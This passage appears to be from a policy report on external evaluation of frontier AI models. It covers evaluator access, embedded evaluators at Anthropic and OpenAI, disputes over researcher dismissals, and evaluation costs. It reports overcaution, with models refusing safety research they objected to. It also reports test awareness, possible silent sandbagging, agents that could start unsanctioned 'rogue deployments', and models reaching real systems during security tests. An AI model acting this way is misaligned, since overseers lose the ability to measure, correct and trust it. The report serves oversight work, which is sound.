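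They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but the ones people reviewed were all false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to help with safety research they objected to.

To measure whether models could tell they were being tested, the team took records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and re-ran the same tasks in the simulation. It then showed a model one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. On these everyday tasks the models did little better than chance, and the best, the Opus 4.5 snapshot, was right 62% of the time. They could still recognize the sabotage scenarios as tests, and their explanations often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was. Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of awareness, a fake-looking environment and the task itself, and they largely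 fixed the first but not the second.

The near-chance result may be slightly too favorable. All the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, and Li and colleagues later found that models judge transcripts partly by which model wrote them, and that Opus 4.5's transcripts looked most like real use. The finding covers only three models, all from Anthropic, because GPT-5 did not take the recognition tests.

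The researchers had the full reasoning text of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and the Opus 4.5 snapshot in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did in the text the researchers could see, but this is weak evidence about GPT-5, which also writes less when it uses tools. A ranking of the four models on this measure would therefore reflect the two companies' disclosure policies.

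The study partly supports Apollo. Much of the improvement came from better simulation, without access to the model's internals. To build the simulation, the team had to intercept Claude Code's requests to Anthropic to learn how it operates, which a developer could have told them. Addressing the gap over GPT-5 required access to raw reasoning, which is an AL1 item. Only the model's recognition of the task itself seems to require white-box tools, because a more realistic simulation cannot make an opportunity for sabotage look routine.

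The follow-up on Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence for those tools. In the results UK AISI gave Anthropic for the system card, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Yet it correctly picked the test out of a pair 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who only counted mentions would have wrongly concluded that the new model was worse at recognizing tests.

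Apollo examined the same model but declined to give a formal assessment. It saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it was being tested, and Apollo judged that it could learn little without long further experiments. UK AISI, by contrast, published its finding with caveats. Both choices are defensible, and a contract should allow an evaluator to make either.

### What deeper access costs

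Developers have reasons to limit access besides avoiding embarrassment. An evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and white-box access might allow someone to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. A helpful-only model could help a malicious evaluator do harm. People who work for several companies in turn may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Reuters reported that information a company treats as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks, so evaluators cannot always avoid asking for trade secrets.

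Giving outside evaluators access also takes staff time. In a comment on an older post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone who seemed to have inside knowledge said METR's early work needed so much engineering support from Anthropic because the company was rebuilding its deployment systems and it was hard to keep the model running for outsiders with proper access controls. Points of contact also kept changing on both sides. The commenter proposed that if ten people at a company can use a model, one person at METR should be able to.

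Evaluation results can be dangerous. Transcripts of biological tests may contain details about pathogens, and a record of a successful attack on a filter shows others how to repeat it. Testing can also do damage directly. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment after models reached real systems during security tests. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's goodwill can lose it from one model to the next. UK AISI had tested Claude Mythos 5 but did not get Mythos 5.1 before release.

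### Ways to protect the model and the findings

| Method | How it works | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | The evaluator sends requests and the weights stay on the developer's servers | Common for black-box work; companies have offered some grey-box functions; white-box use on closed models untried by outsiders as of January 2026 |
| On-site work | The evaluator uses the developer's offices and computers | METR has it at Anthropic |
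| Confidentiality agreements | The evaluator accepts legal limits on what it can disclose | In use, including for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Secure reading rooms, escorts and vetting | Screened people read documents that never leave the building | Routine in other industries; proposed for AI |
| Secure enclaves | Protected hardware runs the test and hides the data even from the machine's operator | Promising, but unproven on very large models |
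| Computing on encrypted data | The evaluator runs tests without ever seeing the model unencrypted | Far from ready for large language models |

The assessments of enclaves and encryption come from *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025). Ten months later, Charnock and colleagues were still asking for more efficient tools, and noted that enclaves need every party online at the same time. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site work but thought it unfeasible without an international body, because states may regard foreign inspectors as spies. Anthropic and METR have since shown that on-site work can succeed when both sides are American, but a European institute that wants to send staff to San Francisco would still face the risk that the US sees them as spies.

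Commissioners can reduce security risks without waiting for new cryptography. Tlaie and Farrell list threats ranging from state espionage to an access key accidentally posted in public. Ordinary precautions, such as accounts that expire, access limited to what each person's role requires, and logs of who opened what, deal with many of the simpler threats. Evaluators can also protect the information they receive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes automated alerts that escalate if nobody resolves them within 12 hours, periodic reviews of who has access, and security tests and audits at least once a year. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality rules must not override protection for whistleblowers.

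### An access request for a biological-risk evaluation

Suppose a health ministry wants to check two claims about a new model: that it would not substantially help someone with basic scientific training plan a biological attack, and that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried.

The evaluator might begin with SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting complex laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A good score shows only that a model has the knowledge, so the ministry should also want an uplift study. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, the only such trial it credits to any of seven developers. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a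 plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, another also had Claude without safeguards, and Deloitte graded the plans. With groups this small, the trial could detect only a large effect.

The request could read as follows:

| Item | What it is for | What the evaluator cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| The version intended for release, with notice of later changes | Ties the results to a product | That the findings apply to the model people will use |
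| A helpful-only version | Separates inability from refusal | That the model lacks dangerous knowledge |
| A switch for the input and output filters | Tests the model and its filters separately | Which layer stopped a request, or what happens if one fails |
| Raw reasoning text, not summaries | Shows whether a wrong answer reflects ignorance, refusal or choice | That an absence of visible sandbagging means much |
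| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's biological data, on the developer's servers | Recovers skills that training suppressed | That the scores are near the model's limit |
| Log-probabilities | Gives more precise estimates from fewer runs | Little, if there is time and money for more runs |
| Activations, and any tool the developer has for suppressing test awareness | Looks for recognition or underperformance that the model does not write down | That silent sandbagging is absent |
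| Biological topics included in and filtered from the training data | Guides the choice of tests | Whether a gap reflects missing data or a poor test |
| The developer's own biological results, methods and transcripts | Shows whether outsiders drew out as much as insiders did | That the developer's reported results are sound |
| Design, thresholds and coverage of the safeguards | Directs attacks to likely weak points | That the safeguards cover every group of users |
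| At least 20 business days, and longer for the trial | Allows new tests, repeats and recruitment | How much the model helps real people |
| A named contact and a secure channel for hazardous results | Gets answers during the work and dangerous findings to people who can act | That the developer can fix a flaw before others learn of it |

If the developer will negotiate on only a few items, the evaluator should prioritize access to the helpful-only version of the model. Without it, the evaluator can still test the safeguards but should not publish conclusions about capability. Activations matter less here than in a test for scheming, but they are still important because transcripts may not reveal sandbagging. Anthropic reviewed a sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 and found no explicit sandbagging, but acknowledged that the review could easily have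 missed subtle sandbagging that the model didn't put in writing.

A developer that refuses to let outsiders run tests might still share its data with them. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, argues that an assessor could reach public conclusions if given all the non-public data behind the assessment and answers to follow-up questions. This would be quicker than outside testing and would give outsiders access to fewer hazardous capabilities. But the ministry would be relying on experiments that the developer designed and ran, and its assessor could point out a missing test but not run it.

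## Placing evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can request access only to what they know to ask for. Evaluators embedded in the company, with access close to an employee's, can also find out what else there is, such as an unannounced model, a log of flagged behaviour, or an engineer who disagrees with the official account. In early 2026 METR took a step towards embedding with four companies at once.

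### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning text, and shared non-public information about the model's abilities, how the company used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR also used its own tests and the findings of the employee who had attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems from inside. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

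METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. These terms were better than usual but applied only to this exercise. In June, OpenAI still had the right to approve METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol.

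METR openly describes the concessions it made. Any company could withdraw without an announcement until it approved the use of its information, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could redact or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, though regulators or customers would probably have found them useful.

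### What evaluators can learn from inside

An evaluator who tests a model through an interface learns how it responds to the evaluator's own questions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a much wider role for embedded evaluators, who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to employees. This access lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which they could not do by prompting the model.

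Embedding evaluators also partly addresses evaluation awareness. They can get records of the company's agents doing real engineering work, which show how the agents behave outside a test. A model may still mistake real work for a test, and someone has to read the records, but this evidence is hard for outside evaluators to get.

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what access can add. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. It drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer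 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just under two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was not false, but an outsider who had read both versions could say how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

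The public still could not check most of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that, commercial sensitivity aside, helping others go faster would worsen the risk METR was studying. That argument is serious, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic, which is progress only as long as METR remains independent.

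McCandlish described this study as separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators, which the company announced while the study was under way.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The programme began with "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September 2026. He argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the proposal, according to *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* (Tom's Hardware).

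On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. Reuters described the three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
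| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company hardware and have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publicly question any redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights.

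Working on company hardware helps the evaluator and also protects the developer. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but a developer will worry less about an evaluator's security if the developer's secrets stay on its own machines.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The ban on customer data may not matter much for METR's work on loss of control, but it would severely limit a team studying self-harm or dependence on chatbots, because that team would need records of real conversations. A commissioner should not assume that the top tier suits every kind of evaluation.

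### OpenAI's promise and its pilots

Altman said on the day of Amodei's essay that OpenAI would also expand access for outside evaluators, and promised them access like an employee's. On 16 November the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The post names four assessors, and their agreements differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
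| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) so far | METR sets priorities within the agreed run; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying the model's internals | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

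Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, testing and internal use, so Apollo can compare how a model behaved in tests with how it behaved in internal use. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will check whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). ITPro reports that OpenAI offers material including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on the project.

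But the assessors do not have the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's project is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points to a larger omission: none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

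Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against mistakes, since employees can be wrong about matters outside their own work. But it also lets OpenAI block Apollo from publishing remarks that would alert an outsider to a problem, at least until Apollo finds other evidence.

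OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Anthropic had also said in September that there were no standards. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but it does not explain why Altman promised more. Goodfire's project seems better described as commissioned research, since OpenAI's staff are its main audience.

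### How far the bank examiner comparison goes

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where examiners work inside the banks they supervise. Like those examiners, METR's staff at Anthropic have desks, see internal documents and stay long enough to notice changes. But resident bank examiners in the United States work for public bodies such as the Federal Reserve. The law entitles them to see a bank's records, the bank cannot choose them or send them away, and their agency can order it to change its conduct. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and although it can publish a warning, it cannot make anyone act on it.

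METR can publish its conclusions without permission, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are largely confidential. A resident evaluator with no legal powers needs this right, because publicity is the only pressure it can apply. Tom's Hardware reports that some critics, citing conflicts of interest among accountants, doubt that private evaluators can ever be enough and want state regulation. A public authority could combine resident evaluators with a legal right of entry, which no AI company's voluntary agreement can provide.

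### Too few people

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison with banking counts against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell thinks six people at a frontier laboratory would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, and that no one would review what they didn't read.

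The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports this. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days on site at OpenAI, and eventually had six. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

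Hiring is not a quick solution either. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website. Placing six at each of the four companies in its spring pilot would take 24 of them.

A small team can find faults even if it cannot rule them out. One METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. Fewer than three full-time researchers produced the study of Anthropic's pace. A team of six should therefore examine a few important claims thoroughly and publish a list of what it did not examine. Krell sensibly suggests checking whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

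### Access that the company can withdraw

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. OpenAI promised employee-like access, but about two months later it had retreated to pilots lasting weeks or months, and nobody outside the company could prevent this. METR's pilot let companies leave silently, partly because METR depends on good relations with them. A reader of METR's summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

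The risk of public embarrassment gives evaluators some protection. Anthropic and OpenAI have made public promises, including in the White House accord, and journalists would notice if six resident evaluators suddenly had to leave. But this works only if the evaluators can announce their departure and explain it, and it does little to stop a company from slowly reducing their access while they stay. A contract can fix a minimum term and require notice, but a legal right of access protects them better because a contract still needs renewal.

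### Evaluators who grow close to their hosts

Familiarity can make evaluators less critical without anyone acting in bad faith. METR acknowledges that its working relationships with companies affected its spring report. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Each decision can be reasonable, but if an evaluator always gives its host the benefit of the doubt, its report will be more favorable to the company than the evidence justifies.

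Money and careers add to the pressure. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, according to thezvi's account of a report in The Information.

There are partial remedies. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR publicly considered it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold, which is some evidence that METR had not been captured. It is weaker evidence about the small omissions that METR describes, because readers never see them. Rotating staff and having colleagues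 who never worked at the company review the draft would probably help more with those omissions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

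OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further but did not publish details. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' public letter and remained committed to outside evaluation.

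The researchers dispute this. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave, verbally and without details, was the way Korbak communicated with METR. Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. Korbak suspects the real cause was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni, who denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, wrote that OpenAI had complained about too much talking to outside safety organisations. Wang wrote that employees would conclude that working closely with outsiders could get them fired.

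The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have facts that it cannot publish without exposing the same sensitive information, or the policy may have been a pretext. But on both accounts, contact with an outside safety group seems to have played some part, and employees who do not know what their former colleagues did wrong cannot know what is safe to say. That uncertainty alone could make interviews less useful. The approved contacts in November's agreements may protect employees by making some conversations clearly permitted, but OpenAI decides who gets that protection. All three researchers criticised those agreements for making it easy for the company to hide things.

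### A checklist for an embedding agreement

An agreement that falls short on several of these points can still be worth signing, as long as nobody describes it as employee-level access.

1. Who chose the evaluators, and can the company reject individual members of the team?
2. Can evaluators search code, documents and internal messages for themselves, or do they receive only what they request? The agreement should list everything that is off limits.
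3. Does the work cover the company's conduct, including whether it keeps its safety commitments, or only its models?
4. Can evaluators speak privately to any employee who agrees to talk? If the company must confirm what they hear, the agreement should set a deadline and allow them to report a refusal.
5. Do employees have written rules on what they can tell evaluators, and protection if they follow them?
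6. Are the team and the schedule large enough for the claims under review? The evaluators should publish a list of what they had no time to examine.
7. Can they say what kind of evidence the company redacted, and how much their conclusions depend on it?
8. What keeps them at a distance from their host? Look for limits on equity and later employment, staff rotation, and a reviewer who has never worked on site.
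9. How can the arrangement end? The company should have to give notice, and the evaluators should be free to announce that they have left and why.

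## Compute, tools and staff, and what an evaluation costs

An evaluator with good access still has to pay to use it. Published costs for running a model through one set of tests range from less than a dollar to several thousand dollars, and few include the evaluators' salaries. A budget should start with the kind of computing the evaluation needs, because "compute" covers four things, and money for one can't always be spent on another.

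### Four uses of compute

| Use | Whose computers | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a model that the developer hosts | The developer's | Credits or a token budget |
| Running test environments, where an agent can use files, tools and other programs | The evaluator's, usually rented | Ordinary servers, plus AI chips if the tasks involve training or simulation |
| Hosting an open-weight model | The evaluator's or a commercial host's | Enough AI chips to hold the model, or a host that keeps no data |
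| Fine-tuning a model or studying its internals | The evaluator's for open weights, the developer's for closed models | Its own chips for the first, the developer's permission for the second |

Many evaluations combine several of these. In *Video2World* (2026), agents had to build interactive simulations from videos. Running nine set-ups on 222 cases cost about $9,700 in fees to the companies that hosted the models, and scoring the results took 286 hours on graphics processors that the researchers had to supply. *FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting test, used closed models through subscriptions of roughly $220 a month, paid $50 to $150 a run for other models, and ran a small search model on a single chip. Its researchers guess that paying by the token for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 might have cost ten times as much. Subscriptions can work well for a university, but a public body shouldn't plan around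 them because the seller can change their limits.

Evaluators don't have to host open-weight models themselves, since many companies rent out access to them. METR uses such companies, but says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has to find a host that runs the model correctly and retains no data, because its private tasks would lose their value if they leaked.

A government that mainly worries about closed American models would get little from buying a large computing cluster, and would do better to spend the money on tokens, servers and staff. A cluster makes much more sense if the government worries about open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

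### The cost formula

Most evaluations of AI agents fit one formula:

*total cost = (tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt) + environments + grading + human baselines + staff*

The costs in brackets recur in full with every new model. Environments and human baselines (the results of people attempting the same tasks) are mostly one-off costs, until the tasks become too easy for new models. Some grading can be automated at low cost, but someone has to check that the automatic grader is accurate.

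The cost per attempt depends mainly on tokens. At every step, an agent sends the model the whole record of the task so far, so the evaluator pays for the same text many times. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of 40 construction-finance tasks with five attempts at each, took roughly 9.9 million input tokens, about 97% of the total, and 0.3 million output tokens. At list prices, that volume would cost about $12 on Claude Haiku 4.5, $35 on Sonnet 4.6 and $57 on Opus 4.8. On open-weight models, it cost between $0.78 and $2.98.

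The harness can affect the cost of an evaluation as much as the model does. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two agents on a web-browsing test. One cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, and the other cost $171 and got 42%. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) cut one part of their fees for *TasteVal*, a test of how well models choose AI experiments, about fivefold with no change in performance. They did this by making better use of caching, in which the provider charges less for text it has already processed. A quoted price is hard to interpret without details of the harness, token limit and caching.

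### What evaluators have paid

The best-known cost estimate comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later analysed the cost of testing a single agent on eight of those benchmarks, and *EarlyEval* (2026) collected costs for individual software benchmarks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, is among the more expensive benchmarks. It requires a model to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code.

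| What the money bought | Published cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at an AI research task by Claude Opus 5.5 | $282 on average | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs | Several hundred dollars | *EarlyEval* |
| One agent on eight benchmarks | About $800 (median) | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| One pass through SWE-bench Multimodal by the costliest of three models | Over $2,200 | *EarlyEval* |
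| One attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode tasks | $2,600 | Epoch AI |
| One attempt at an AI research task by a human expert | $9,123 on average | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| One agent reproducing 20 research papers (PaperBench) | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 attempts | About $40,000 | Kapoor and colleagues |

The last of these works out at less than $2 an attempt, but Kapoor and colleagues ran each combination of model and benchmark only once. Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats, enough to give some indication of reliability, would raise the cost to roughly $320,000. Repeats matter because an agent's results can vary widely between runs. On one customer-service test, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times.

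Grading can cost more than the test. For PaperBench, each attempt at a paper cost about $400 in model fees. A small model could grade the attempt for $66, but o1, a more capable model, would have cost about $830. A cheap grader or a careless scoring rule can also produce misleading scores, so someone has to read enough transcripts to catch the errors. In the original version of the customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

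Human baselines are often the largest cost of an evaluation. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, and if each made one attempt, the baseline cost about $219,000. Building the eight tasks took around 240 hours. Testing Opus 5.5, which made six attempts at each of the seven tasks it did not refuse, cost about $12,000. Once the tasks and baselines exist, adding a model is cheap, so an organisation gets far more for its money by testing every major release than by commissioning a single study.

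METR's original time-horizon measurements show why human baselines are so expensive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. At $120 an hour, a reasonable price for a skilled engineer, that is about $300,000. On the longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR generally estimates how long a task takes from the successful ones. At that success rate, an evaluator who wanted three usable times for a 16-hour task would need to pay for about six attempts, or $11,500. Human baselines for a hundred such tasks would cost over $1.1 million, not counting the cost of testing any models.

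### How many attempts it takes to see something rare

A model that sabotages one task in a thousand will still score very well on a benchmark, so average scores are a poor guide to risk. Evaluators can use basic probability to calculate how many attempts they need to catch such sabotage.

Suppose the behaviour occurs with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of not seeing it on one attempt is 1 − *p*, so the chance of not seeing it in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

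1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a behaviour has a 0.001 probability of appearing in each attempt, an evaluator needs at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) attempts, which rounds up to 2,995, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Dividing three by the probability gives a close approximation, here 3,000. At an illustrative $20 an attempt, 2,995 attempts would cost $59,900 for one behaviour in one model.

Epoch AI reports that it cost $251 for Claude Opus 4.7 to rebuild a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines. The table uses that figure to show what the same search would cost on long tasks.

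| Frequency of the behaviour | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it | At $20 each | At $251 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $6,000 | $75,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $60,000 | $752,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $599,000 | $7.5 million |

METR makes six attempts at each task. Six attempts are enough to be 95% sure of seeing a behaviour at least once only if it occurs at least 39% of the time. METR uses its attempts to estimate success rates over a whole suite of tasks, but runs designed to measure capability provide very little evidence about rare misbehaviour on any particular task.

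These figures are minimums. If an automatic grader spots only 80% of the cases, the evaluator needs 3,744 attempts, about $75,000 at $20 each. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts will also produce about 30 false alarms for people to read. Five people working full time for two weeks would cost another $47,600, nearly as much as the attempts, at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts.

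If an evaluator sees no misbehaviour in 2,995 attempts, it can conclude that the behaviour probably occurs less than once in 1,000 attempts under those conditions. A model that handles a million similar tasks a day could still misbehave hundreds of times a day. The least safe assumption behind this estimate is that the attempts are independent of one another. If a model sabotages work only when it learns that it is about to be replaced, 2,995 attempts without that detail will not reveal the sabotage. An evaluator usually has to spread its attempts over many scenarios, so it learns less about each.

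### Longer tasks and falling prices

Two trends pull the cost in opposite directions. Cottier estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of between nine and 900 a year. That range is so wide that only its lower end is much use for planning. Even at that lower rate, the $60,000 search would cost under $7,000 a year later, if the evaluator looked for the behaviour in a model no more capable than before.

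Evaluators of frontier models have to test the newest model, often at the highest price, on tasks long enough to challenge it. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 a task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode attempt cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human help. MirrorCode's leaderboard now allows each attempt seven days and 10 billion tokens, and a new model makes 90 attempts. At $251 each, those would cost about $22,600.

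The last gains in a model's performance tend to be the most expensive to elicit. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of equivalent human work. For GPT-5, he got about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per attempt. The prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may have been too high. Ord concluded that even the hourly cost was rising and that the best performance might soon be uneconomic.

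In a published rebuttal, Redwood Research argues that costs per task are rising because the tasks are longer, and that frontier models still cost roughly 3% of what a person would at the task length where the models succeed half the time. The two sides disagree about whether AI will be affordable as labour, but this matters less to an evaluator, because on either account longer tasks cost more to run. If Redwood is right and a human engineer costs $120 an hour, each attempt costs about $58 for a 16-hour task and $360 for a 100-hour task.

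An evaluator also has reason to spend more on computing than a business would. Ord reports that METR keeps running a model until its performance levels off, and sometimes uses many times more computing than it turns out to have needed. The extra computing is the only way to know that the score has stopped rising.

On older tests made up of separate questions, researchers could cut computing by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, Hugging Face estimates a possible reduction of only two to three and a half times. That method selects tasks of medium difficulty in order to rank models, so it doesn't help evaluators find rare or extreme behaviour. UK AISI runs cheap tests first and reserves expensive ones for surprising results, which seems a better way to save money. Cottier thought that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions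 of dollars a year, which seems right, if anything low, for an institute that covers several risks and developers.

### Shared tools, and what they leave to do

Inspect, the free framework from UK AISI, handles prompts, conversations, agents' tools and grading by other models. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tested agents on cyber attack and defence, used Inspect to record cost, tokens and tool calls, and set a spending limit on each run without telling the agent. This made it possible to work out from one set of runs how success would have changed with a smaller budget, which a commissioner needs to know before paying for a larger one.

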